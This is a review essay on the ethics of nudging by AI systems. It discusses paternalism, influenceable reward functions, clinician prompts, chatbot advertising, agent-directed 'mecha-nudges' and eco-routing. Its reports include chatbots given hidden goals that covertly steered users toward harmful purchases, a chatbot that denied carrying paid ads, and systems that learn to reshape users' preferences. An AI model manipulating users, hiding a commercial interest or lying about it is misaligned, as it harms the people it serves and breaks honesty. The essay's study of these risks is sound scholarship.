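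Sunstein also denies that the standard was meant to rebut the charge of paternalism. He embraces a mild form, paternalism about means, and compares it to a GPS, which can find a better route than the driver but leaves the destination to her. Sugden answers that if every hired expert counts as a paternalist, the word loses its meaning. The comparison is still useful because a driver chooses her own destination, while the insurer chose the walking coach's target of 7,000 steps.

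### Whose idea of her interests?

In *The richness of personal interests*, the philosopher Mark White (2013) objects to the planner's role itself, arguing that even honest planners can't know a person's interests and so substitute their own idea of them. Health and savings are reasonable interests, but they may not matter most to a particular person on a particular day. Someone who eats a doughnut may have good reasons that no behavioural model includes.

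White also rejects high uptake as evidence that a nudge has succeeded. Thaler and Sunstein call automatic pension enrolment a success because many more employees end up enrolled. For White, this shows only that the default changed what people did, since inertia would just as easily keep someone enrolled who had good reason to leave. By the same logic, a low rate of deleted calendar entries doesn't prove that the insurer's customers wanted the walks.

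Sunstein's best answer to White is again to let people choose their own ends and help them only with the means. Personalisation might also narrow the knowledge gap between the nudger and the person nudged. White allows that partners and close friends may recognise our bad decisions, and an AI coach with a year of conversations and location data knows some things that a friend would. But it has mostly learned what the customer does. If she has skipped forty walks, the coach cannot tell from that record alone whether she lacks willpower or would rather spend the time with her daughter.

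### When the nudge changes the judge

The customer might also come to want what the coach wants for her. Sunstein himself raises this worry about nudges, citing the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero loves Big Brother. A system that learns from people's responses could come to change what they want without anyone planning it, just as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to win approval in harmful ways.

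*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem in mathematical form. Engineers usually describe what a person wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In simplified notation, *R*(θ, *a*) is the value of action *a* to her when she is in state θ. Because the AI's actions can change θ, designers have to choose which state's reward function the AI should maximise.

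Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coach can either promote daily streaks or stay silent, and that the customer values silence at 0 in every state. At the start she values a week of streaks at −2. After one week she becomes attached to her streak, and from then on she values each week of streaks at +3. In the table, θ₀ is her state at the start, θₜ is her state at the beginning of week *t*, counting from zero, and θₙ is her state after the last week.

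| Whose judgement counts | Value of week *t* | One week of streaks | Four weeks of streaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial self | *R*(θ₀, *a*ₜ) | −2 | 4 × (−2) = −8 |
| Her final self | *R*(θₙ, *a*ₜ) | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Her current self, week by week | *R*(θₜ, *a*ₜ) | −2 | −2 + 3 × 3 = 7 |

A coach that serves her initial self says nothing about streaks. One that serves her final self promotes them even for a single week, because a week is enough for her to come to approve. One that serves her current self promotes them if it plans at least two weeks ahead, since the later gains then outweigh the bad first week.

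Each standpoint has drawbacks. Serving the initial self can hold a person to his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, and that goes on encouraging those patterns. Serving the initial self can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

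If an AI system is judged by the preferences a user ends up with, it may influence the user in any way that the user approves of afterward. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this standard and RLHF, in which people rate answers after reading them.

Serving the current self, which is roughly what recommender systems do when they learn from clicks, can reward a system for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid clickbait that makes the user trust it less later.

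The numbers alone don't show which standpoint is right. Suppose the coach promotes walks in the park instead of streaks, and the customer finds the first week dull (−2) but then discovers that she loves the walks (+3). The table is the same, but the coach's persistence now looks like a favour. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own examples. Someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

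Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective requires that every self the person could become should rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Streaks fail this test because her initial self rates them at −8. The walks in the park also fail, and in many settings only inaction passes. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that designers know the reward function for every state, which they never do with real customers. Carroll and colleagues reasonably reply that if the problem remains even with perfect knowledge, better data won't remove it.

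### Steering or helping people think

Nudges may also weaken a person's judgement even when each one is good for her. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, develops IEEE's worry that nudging might infantilise people. It imagines someone who lets a choice engine pick her car, her insurance and her career moves for ten years. Each choice may be better than her own, but she has stopped practising judgement, which John Stuart Mill compared to a muscle. As her judgement weakens, it becomes more sensible to defer to the engine, and her freedom to decline means less because she can no longer tell when to use it.

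As evidence, Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. This is a warning for tutoring software but weaker evidence about nudges, because schoolwork exists to build skills, whereas a driver may not mind losing the ability to read a road map. The worry is most serious for skills people need to run their own lives, such as working out what they want.

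In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Koralus proposes an alternative. He accepts that people face too many decisions to manage without help, but he thinks that large-scale AI nudging would undermine their autonomy, by which he means ownership of their own judgements. He also objects to the personalisation that Sunstein defends, because people who all get different nudges have no shared experience on which to base a public complaint.

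Koralus bases his alternative on what he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. His example is a hurried food delivery customer who usually orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would choose the same after careful thought. When the app displays a large sign about what is most popular today, fear of missing out makes him order something else. Although the sign is true and removes no option, it has led him to abandon his usual choice for one he couldn't defend.

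Koralus wants AI systems to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions but doesn't push them towards the tutor's own answers. Koralus also wants these systems to be private and under the user's control. A coach built this way would ask the customer which walks she had wanted to take last week and what got in the way, instead of booking a walk for 12:30.

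Questions such as "Have you thought about what sitting does to your heart?" can also steer people. Koralus admits that a sophist can resemble a philosopher, and so requires the system itself to be seeking the truth. But hidden goals are still a problem, because a user can't tell from a question why the system chose it. The proposal is also a design sketch that hasn't been tested in a trial, and a reminder would suit Luke better than a conversation because his only problem is forgetting his pills.

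Boosts are a more modest way of protecting judgement. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that the case for bans is stronger when nearly everyone errs, and that nudges often do better than bans when people differ. In his view, antipaternalism, which accepts boosts at most, makes sense when people differ but are also informed and unbiased. But these conditions describe people as they are now, and someone who errs today may be able to learn.

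A boost is better if the decision recurs, the person can learn the skill in reasonable time, and she wants to learn it. Planning walks around a working day meets the first two conditions for most people. A nudge is better for forgetfulness and for difficult decisions that people rarely get to practise, such as choosing a pension plan.

### A procedure for the walking coach

These arguments don't rule out nudging a person for her own good, but they show that neither the planner's opinion nor the person's later approval is enough to prove that the nudge helped. The insurer could take five steps to get better evidence.

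1. **Record her goal before the first nudge.** The coach asks what she wants and what she wouldn't give up for it, without mentioning 7,000 steps. Because answers can depend on context, it asks again a few days later, at another time of day and in different words. Suppose she writes both times that she wants less back pain and free evenings with her daughter. That is a goal the coach can serve. If her answers conflict, it should offer her options but not steer.
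2. **Nudge only towards that goal.** A reminder to stand up at eleven qualifies. An evening walk to rescue a streak doesn't, even if it would bring her to 7,000 steps. The goal should also expire, say after three months, so that the coach doesn't hold her to an old wish.
3. **Ask again later.** The coach should first stay silent for two weeks. Otherwise she would be judging the nudges while still under their influence, which is Sugden's complaint about asking people straight afterwards. It then shows her the original answer and asks whether she still agrees with it.
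4. **Look for regret.** General satisfaction proves little, since Mary was satisfied with either plan. It is more useful to ask about particular occasions, such as whether she is glad that she left lunch early on Tuesday. If she regrets what she once asked for, that kind of nudge should stop. If she now values something that her earlier self rejected, the coach should show her both answers and let her decide, without counting her change of mind as a success.
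5. **Prefer a boost where she can learn the skill.** The coach could teach her to plan her own walks and book fewer of them each week as she learns. The two silent weeks then serve as a test. If she keeps walking as she intended, it should stop booking walks for her.

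## Nudging people for someone else's benefit

The procedure for the walking coach assumes that the nudge is meant to benefit the customer. Many nudges are meant to benefit someone else, such as a shop that wants to make a sale or an employer that wants a task done, and the person nudged may gain nothing. Some of these nudges are still easy to defend, such as one used in cancer care.

### Prompting clinicians to ask what patients want

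Most people with cancer die without a recorded conversation about what they want from their treatment. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) give two reasons in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months, and clinicians' habits are hard to change. The University of Pennsylvania Health System tried to address both problems by nudging its own staff.

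Every Thursday, an algorithm used health records to estimate the 180-day risk of death for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician then received an email showing how many of these conversations she had held in the past four weeks and how that compared with her colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six of her highest-risk patients, leaving out anyone whose risk was below 10 percent. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded her to consider having the conversation, unless she had ticked a box to opt out.

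The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients in 2019. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which clinics start the nudges one after another in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Clinicians recorded a conversation in 3.6 percent of encounters with high-risk patients before the nudges and in 15.2 percent afterwards. The rate also rose among patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

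*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect lasted. The study covered 20,506 patients over 40 weeks, and the rate of serious illness conversations in high-risk encounters rose from 3.4 to 13.5 percent. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last two weeks fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent. Rates of hospice enrolment, intensive care and death in hospital did not change.

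Whether the drop in late treatment benefits patients depends on what they wanted. In a later trial in the same health system, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) sent some patients a short questionnaire, and 62 percent of those who answered were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. The main benefit of the conversation is that the clinician finds out which patients feel this way. Manz and colleagues didn't measure patients' mood or quality of life, though they cite an earlier trial in which training clinicians with the same conversation guide eased patients' anxiety and depression.

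The nudge is defensible even if the clinician gains nothing from it and has to spend time on a difficult conversation. Finding out what a dying patient wants is already part of her job, and all the clinicians had trained for it. She knows who is sending the message and why. She can also postpone the conversation if she thinks the timing is wrong, and the prompt includes no recommendation about what the patient should choose.

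### The employer's side of the same case

This is also a case of an employer nudging its workers, which makes the peer comparison seem more concerning than the text message. A clinician can ignore a text more easily than a ranking from the organisation that decides her pay and promotion. Manz and colleagues describe an opt-out for the texts but none for the weekly emails. The university's ethics board waived informed consent because it judged the risk to clinicians and patients to be minimal.

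The ranking may not be necessary. Clinicians in the first trial had already been getting weekly peer comparisons for about a year before the new nudges began, and their conversation rate with high-risk patients was still only 3.6 percent. Takvorian and colleagues tested the comparisons with 4,450 high-risk patients. With text reminders alone, 11.2 percent of patients had a recorded conversation within six months. Adding peer comparisons gave 11.5 percent, which is no real difference. The rate reached 14.1 percent only when patients also got the questionnaire, and that result was barely significant. A hospital could probably drop the peer comparisons, which are the hardest part to refuse, and lose little.

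The clinician's duty also limits what her employer may nudge her to do. Suppose the same emails ranked clinicians by how many scans they ordered, because scans bring in money. The technique would be the same, but no clinician has a duty to order scans that her patients don't need.

### A chatbot with something to sell

Customers have no duty to buy anything, so commercial nudges lack this justification. They can also do damage. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. They told the neutral chatbot to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of moving the user towards a particular bad option. Its instructions gave 100 points for success, 50 if the user preferred another bad option and none if the user preferred the best one. The third had the same goal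 plus a list of manipulation tactics, such as false urgency. All three had the participant's personality scores.

About half of the participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. In each case one option suited the stated needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that buyers could only pre-order, an over-budget product with needless features, and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees. The rest of the participants considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Everyone rated the four options before and after talking with the chatbot for at least ten turns.

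| Chatbot | Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | Purchases: shifted to the best option | Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional problems: shifted to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these decisions. This suggests that banning particular tactics would not be enough, because a capable model can pursue a bad goal without being given any. Participants also had trouble noticing the hidden goal. In the purchase scenarios, 87 percent of those who used the chatbot with a hidden goal but no list of tactics called it helpful, and 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

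Some people also changed their minds for the worse with the neutral chatbot, which had no hidden goal, so the effect of the hidden goal on purchases is the difference of about 33 percentage points. The products were imaginary and nobody spent their own money. The experiment also gave the chatbot a goal that always conflicted with the user's interests, whereas a real seller's product is sometimes the right one. The results are therefore much better evidence of what a chatbot can do to a trusting user than of what chatbots currently do.

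### Advertisements in chatbot answers

A more ordinary commercial goal is to mention a sponsor's product. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that did this. It matched each request to one of 576 topics and inferred the user's interests and personality from her messages. It then picked one of ten products for that topic at random, to imitate an advertising auction, and worked it into the answer. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and others saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

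About half of the people shown the ad label missed it. Most people who were shown ads noticed brands or products, but many didn't realise these were ads. Some mistook the product links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the experiment, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads.

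The answers were in fact slightly worse. Tang and Shin (2026) put the loss at 3 to 4 percent on many tasks in the Fast Company Middle East version of *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, their article about the research for a general audience. User ratings therefore favored the worse answers, as they did in OpenAI's comparison test before the GPT-4o update. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and got a draft that had the applicant praising the design tool Canva.

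Opinions changed once participants knew about the ads. Many called them manipulative or intrusive, and those shown the label trusted the chatbot less. Only a handful clicked on the label, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the ads. One reported that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A chatbot that carries ads should at least answer that question truthfully, since users turn to it for the answer.

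OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the current rules. Labelled ads may appear below answers on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The system chooses them by the topic of the conversation and, if the user leaves personalisation on, by past chats and saved memories. Relevance and advertisers' bids affect the ranking. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it identifies as under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics.

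OpenAI states that the ads run on separate systems and don't influence answers, and that by default ChatGPT can't see which ad a user is shown. If so, an ad below the answer is much closer to an ordinary search ad than to what Tang and colleagues built. It can still work as a nudge, because timing is part of choice architecture. OpenAI points out that people often use ChatGPT while "working toward a decision", which is when an advertiser would want to reach them. In March the company reported low dismissal rates and no effect on its measures of trust. The dismissal rates are weak evidence, since people may ignore an ad instead of dismissing it.

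Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later, and Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus now carry them too, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026). Anthropic keeps ads out of conversations with Claude, according to AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*.

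### Steering the user's agent

If an AI agent does the shopping, a seller may be able to influence the agent instead of the user. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how options are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice noticeably harder for humans. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a product description. A human shopper who can see the reviews would skip over the phrase, but an agent might give it weight. Mecha-nudges differ from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that act directly on the model.

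Frey and Ethayarajh looked for such changes in over six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They measured in four steps how much a listing's text reveals about an AI model's decision on it.

1. GPT-5-mini read each listing and decided whether to select it or pass.
2. The researchers balanced the sample so that half of the decisions were selections. Without the text, a guesser can then do no better than a coin toss, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit.
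3. They trained a smaller model to predict the decisions from the text, and another copy to predict them without it.
4. They compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to the actual decision. The information in a listing is log₂(*p* with text ÷ *p* without text). If the text raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the listing contains log₂(1.6), or about 0.68 bits.

Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained an average of 0.645 bits of information about whether a model would choose the product, because even ordinary product text helps predict that choice. The maximum is 1 bit, so the average could rise by at most 0.355 bits. Later listings contained 0.143 bits more, which is 40 percent of the possible increase. This is roughly like predicting the model's decision with 86 percent confidence instead of 78 percent.

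A higher figure means only that the decision became more predictable, not that the model chose more products. A word like "junk" also raises the figure, because it makes rejection more certain. Human shoppers saw no comparable change. In a separate survey, the newer listings contained 0.015 bits less information for them, a difference that could easily be chance. The spread of AI-written text doesn't seem to explain the result either, since having GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings raised the figure by only 0.019 bits.

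It is unknown whether sellers did this on purpose. They may have copied successful competitors, or the text may have changed for some other reason. The changes may increase sales. Among newer listings that the model would select, an extra bit was associated with 15.5 percent more reviews, a rough proxy for sales, after the researchers accounted for the seller and the age of the listing. But this is a correlation, and the study used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for the agents that real shoppers use.

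Controlled experiments show more directly that agents respond to nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. Some agents encountered a default and others a social-influence nudge, which appeals to what other people do, and both kinds of nudge influenced the agents' choices.

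More reasoning weakened the effect of defaults on agents, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social-influence nudges, mainly in the smaller ones. A plausible explanation is that a preselected option gives an agent nothing to reason about, whereas the behaviour of other shoppers looks like evidence. A user therefore can't protect herself just by choosing the setting with the most reasoning. Frey and Ethayarajh also cite experiments by Cherep and colleagues in which agents were more susceptible than humans to nudges designed for humans.

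AI agents make the question of permission harder, because when someone nudges an agent, the user bears the consequences but never sees the nudge. The closest human parallel is a salesman who takes a company's purchasing manager to lunch and charms the manager into buying overpriced paper, which the company pays for.

### When is it permissible?

A person who has been nudged for someone else's benefit might object that she had no duty to do what the nudge encouraged, that doing it left her worse off, that she didn't know who would benefit, or that she couldn't easily refuse. Each objection suggests a condition that such a nudge should meet.

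*Duty or role.* The nudge asks for something that she already owes, as with the clinicians. This covers only what the role requires.

The *no net loss* condition requires that the nudge leave the person being nudged no worse off. It matters most when she has no duty to whoever benefits. A clinician may lose half an hour to a conversation without being wronged, but a shopper who owes the seller nothing shouldn't end up with the worse fitness tracker. People can also knowingly accept a loss for others, as volunteers in clinical trials do, but then their consent justifies the loss.

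An interest is *disclosed* when the user knows, at the time of the nudge, who gains from it. A label that half of users miss doesn't achieve this.

*Easy refusal.* She can decline a single nudge or the whole series without being punished. Emotional pressure, such as a companion app pleading with her to stay, can violate this condition even if the buttons for declining work.

A nudge should meet the last two conditions and at least one of the first two. It may be legal without doing so.

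One objection is that all selling steers people. Supermarkets put chocolate next to the till, and shop assistants praise the more expensive coat. If nobody imposes a duty on them or requires a disclosure form, it seems unfair to do so for a chatbot.

Part of the answer is that shoppers know a shop assistant is there to sell. Sabour and colleagues point out that consumers recognise the commercial intent of advertising and are sceptical of it, but mostly take an AI assistant's recommendations to be unbiased. The conditions also apply to people, so a human financial adviser who hides a commission violates them too. Placing chocolate by the till roughly meets them, because shoppers know the supermarket wants to sell it and can easily walk past it.

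The reply is partly right. A shop assistant doesn't have to recommend the competitor across the street, so "no net loss" can't always mean "no worse than with the best possible advice". The right comparison depends on how the system presents the product. An ad in a labelled box is presented as an ad, so the fair comparison is with no ad. A recommendation inside an answer is presented as advice, so the fair comparison is with the best answer the chatbot could have given. By that standard, an ad woven into an answer causes a loss if it makes the answer even slightly worse, however decent the product is.

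| Case | Duty or role? | No net loss? | Interest disclosed? | Easy to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to cancer clinicians | Yes | Costs time, but the duty covers it | Yes | Texts yes, peer rankings less so |
| Chatbot with a hidden sales goal | No | No | No | No, as few people notice |
| Ads woven into answers, with a small label | No | No, answers get slightly worse | To about half of users | Hardly |
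| Labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers | No | Probably, if answers stay independent | Yes | Single ads yes, all ads at a price |
| Etsy listings that sway agents | No | Unknown | Not to the user | Only if the agent resists |

The ChatGPT case depends on OpenAI's claim that the answers are independent of the ads, which could be tested by rerunning the same prompts without ads. To get rid of ads altogether, a user must pay for a higher plan or accept fewer messages and no image generation. This is less of a problem than it looks, because she has no claim to an unlimited free service and can scroll past an ad with almost no effort. She can also turn off personalisation without losing any features.

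The value of the free service could also justify ads woven into the answers, but only if the user knows about them. She might then reasonably accept slightly worse advice in exchange for not paying. However, woven-in ads appeal to advertisers mostly because users don't know about them.

The Etsy listings are harder to judge because some of the changes may be good for buyers. Stating the material and size more clearly makes an agent's decision more predictable and also helps the user get what she wanted, but adding an empty phrase that influences only agents doesn't help her. Agents could make this easier to check by telling the user which parts of a listing decided the choice, although a model's account of its own reasons isn't always reliable.

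A customer owes her insurer premiums and honest answers, but she has no duty to walk 7,000 steps a day. The insurer's walking coach must therefore leave her no worse off. In the earlier example of the sore knee, "Keep your streak" harmed her, so it fails this test however the insurer presents the app. The short walk did her some good, but less than resting would have. If the insurer presents the app as her personal coach, she is entitled to be told to rest. If it presents the app as its programme for reducing claims, suggesting the short walk passes, because the walk still leaves her better off than no message would. In both cases she must be able to mute the app without any effect on her premium, because charging her for refusing would go beyond nudging.

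## Nudging people for the benefit of society

A nudge can also serve the public, for example by cutting air pollution or raising money for flood victims. These aims are more attractive than a company's profit, but the burden may still fall on the person nudged, and someone has to decide what counts as good for society. Such nudges are easiest to defend when they encourage people to do something they already owe, such as paying tax, and hardest when they encourage good deeds that nobody can demand, such as giving to charity.

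### Robots that encourage charity

In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin (2016) ask whether roboticists should build companion robots that nudge their owners to give to charity. A robot with data about heart disease in its owner's family might suggest a donation to a heart charity. It could wait for a moment when she is receptive, then look sad if she declines and happy if she gives. Borenstein and Arkin's *Robotic Nudges* extends the question to nudging owners to treat other people more justly. A robot might find a free evening in its owner's calendar and suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign. It might also tap her while she works if her child has been alone in front of the television for a long time.

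Some of their arguments favour such robots. People are forgetful and easily distracted, and advertisers already use similar techniques to sell things. An owner could decide which prompts her robot may give and could switch it off, which is more control than she has over a friend who nags her. And if robots could make people more empathetic, the world would presumably be better.

However, deliberately manipulating a rational person may fail to respect her, even for a good cause. The techniques are also easy to abuse. A company could use a robot's detailed profile of its owner to sell her things, and a hacker could redirect her generosity to a dubious cause. She could also give so much to a good cause that she can no longer pay her bills. Empathy is also not a dependable guide, because people can come to feel it for a radical group with harmful aims.

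Borenstein and Arkin expect that robots can change people's behavior in the short term, but they doubt that current robots could change anyone's character. They cite Ham and Midden's work on robots that encourage people to save energy, in which social feedback seemed to work better than factual feedback. Saving energy usually saves money too, so this work is weak evidence that a robot could persuade people to give money away.

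Borenstein and Arkin also compare three designs that give the owner different amounts of control. In the first, she has to switch the prompts on. In the second, the prompts continue until she switches them off. In the third, there is "no way out" except to stop using the robot. They liken the third design to speed limiters in cars, which restrict drivers for the good of society. They don't recommend one design over the others, and they leave open whether designers should put the owner or society first.

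The comparison with speed limiters doesn't apply to charity. A speeding driver can kill someone, and other people have a right not to face that danger, but a heart charity has no such claim on this owner's money. Even people who believe in a duty to help others usually think each person may decide whom to help and how. A robot can therefore remind its owner of a cause she has chosen, but it shouldn't choose one for her. Its maker should also refuse payments from charities, because they would give the company a financial interest in her donations.

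### Preventing harm to others

Many choices harm other people, and preventing that harm is a stronger reason for nudging than the hope of making someone more generous. Guala and Mittone (2013), in *A Political Justification of Nudging*, argue that preventing harm to others justifies many of Thaler and Sunstein's examples better than paternalism does. They describe Ann, a young woman who can spend her spare money on travel or put it into a pension. She prefers a fun youth to a boring one, a wealthy retirement to a poor one, and rest to work in old age. If she travels now, she can't have both wealth and rest later. She thinks mainly about fun when she is young, so she travels, but in old age she no longer thinks about the fun and regrets her choice.

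Enrolling Ann in a pension plan by default therefore favours her older self over her younger one. A planner could instead help old Ann to remember her travels fondly, so that she regrets less. Guala and Mittone see no neutral way to decide between the two selves. They consider addiction different because a person's long-standing preference gives way only for short periods.

Guala (2017), in *A Political Justification of Nudges*, addresses this problem by considering what Ann's choice costs other people. A large group of old people without savings can press the government to make younger people support them. He thinks this has already happened in southern Europe, through higher taxes, low unemployment benefits and obstacles to retirement. A default pension plan may then be justified even if Ann doesn't benefit, because it spares other people a large cost and she can still opt out.

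This avoids having to find out what Ann truly prefers, which was the main difficulty with nudging people for their own good. It also fits John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. *Legal nudges and the harm principle* (2025) argues that even paternalistic nudges are compatible with this principle, with some qualifications, because they don't create obligations or prohibitions for the person nudged. If so, a nudge can satisfy the principle without preventing any harm to others. Preventing harm still matters, though, because it is a reason for Ann to bear the burden.

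Preventing harm to others is a hard justification to limit, because almost every choice burdens someone else in some way. Guala and Mittone accept that the size of this burden depends on local norms. In much of Europe the public pays for health care, so a poor diet imposes more costs on others there than in a country where patients pay their own bills. By this reasoning, a country with more generous public health care would have more reason to steer what its citizens eat. Operators should therefore have to show that the harm is substantial and that the nudge reduces it, since some road-safety messages have failed to reduce the harm they targeted.

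### Adding a carbon price to choice engines

Sunstein suggests that his choice engines could account for externalities, the costs or benefits that a person's choice has for others. An engine for car buyers could use the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage done by a ton of emissions. He sets it at $100 for simplicity. To use invented figures, suppose one car costs $3,000 less to buy and run than another but emits 20 tons more over its life. The extra emissions do $2,000 of damage, so the cheaper car still ranks higher if the two are otherwise equal.

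When Sunstein tried a prompt of this kind on ChatGPT in 2024, it recommended vehicles "with the lowest possible emissions" and put the Tesla Model 3 first, without giving any prices. ChatGPT treated the cost of carbon as a reason to cut emissions at any expense, although the figure is meant to show how much is worth spending to cut them. The exchange illustrates what a chatbot might suggest, but it is not evidence that such suggestions change what people buy.

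According to Sunstein, an engine could include externalities by default or only when the user asks, and it could show its rankings with and without them. Showing both rankings seems best, because the user can then see what she would give up by making the greener choice.

Counting externalities also complicates personalisation. Sunstein writes that reports about home energy use save people money on average, but that some people would pay not to receive them. An engine designed only for its user's benefit would stop sending reports to these people, but one that also counts emissions might continue, since some of them may waste the most energy.

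### The greener route

Navigation apps already steer drivers towards routes with lower emissions. Google Maps predicts how much fuel or energy each route will use. If the most efficient route is also the fastest, the app selects it by default, as Highways News' *Google’s eco-friendly routing “cuts 1.2m tonnes of carbon”* reports, and the driver loses no time. If the most efficient route is slower, the app recommends it only when the saving is meaningful and the extra driving time is small, according to Google's *AI for sustainability*. The app also shows the relative saving, so that drivers can compare the two routes and choose.

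How small the increase should be depends on what the driver's time is worth. Suppose the greener route saves 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide. If a tonne does $200 of damage, this spares other people 4 cents of damage, and the driver also saves 9 cents of fuel. Her time is worth $20 an hour, or about 0.56 cents a second. These figures are all illustrative.

| Delay | Cost of her time | Driver's net gain | Gain to others | Total gain |
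|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.6 cents | 3.4 cents | 4 cents | 7.4 cents |
| 20 seconds | 11.1 cents | −2.1 cents | 4 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 30 seconds | 16.7 cents | −7.7 cents | 4 cents | −3.7 cents |

The driver breaks even when the delay costs her 9 cents, or about 16 seconds, and society as a whole breaks even at 13 cents, or about 23 seconds. If the delay is shorter than 16 seconds, the route benefits everyone. Between 16 and 23 seconds, others gain more than the driver loses, so the nudge benefits society at her expense. Beyond 23 seconds, the route costs society more than it yields, and the app shouldn't recommend it on these grounds.

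The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. At Sunstein's $100 a ton, the upper one falls to about 20 seconds. If the driver's time is worth only $10 an hour, both thresholds double, to about 32 and 47 seconds. A driver about to miss a train would value her time much more highly, and a default suited to the average driver would be wrong for her.

In this example, more than two-thirds of the benefit goes to the driver. Drivers also receive most of the benefit from fuel-economy rules for new cars. Sunstein cites an estimate by the US Department of Transportation under President Obama that its rules would bring $633 billion in benefits over fifteen years, with 84 percent coming from fuel savings and about 8 percent from reductions in carbon dioxide. An app that advertises a route as good for the planet may therefore mainly serve the driver, and it should display both benefits.

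Real delays seem to be roughly the size at which the thresholds matter. *A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (2024) compared routes from Google Maps for 44,794 trips. The most fuel-efficient route took less than 2.5 percent longer than the fastest one, or less than about 23 seconds on a fifteen-minute trip. The fuel savings weren't always large either.

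Google estimates that fuel-efficient routing prevented emissions of more than 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. It compared the fuel used on the greener routes that drivers chose with the fuel it predicted for the fastest routes. The comparison overstates the effect of the nudge if some drivers would have taken the greener route anyway. Google says that nobody has independently verified the figures.

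The saving per person can be tiny. Google estimates that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025, together saving 2.1 million litres of fuel and about 4,000 tonnes of emissions. That is 47 millilitres and 89 grams per person for the month, and at $200 a tonne the emissions are worth less than 2 cents. But ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* reports 500 million trips a month worldwide and more than 2.7 million tonnes avoided in 2024, which works out to about 450 grams per trip. Differences in cars and fuel are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two sets of figures probably don't cover the same kinds of trips.

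Adding up individual trips can also mislead because drivers affect one another. If an app sends thousands of cars down the same efficient road, the road may become congested and stop being efficient. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) simulates large-scale green routing in six American cities, with different weights on travel time and carbon. The paper notes that earlier research focused almost entirely on minimising individual emissions.

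### Prompting taxpayers in India

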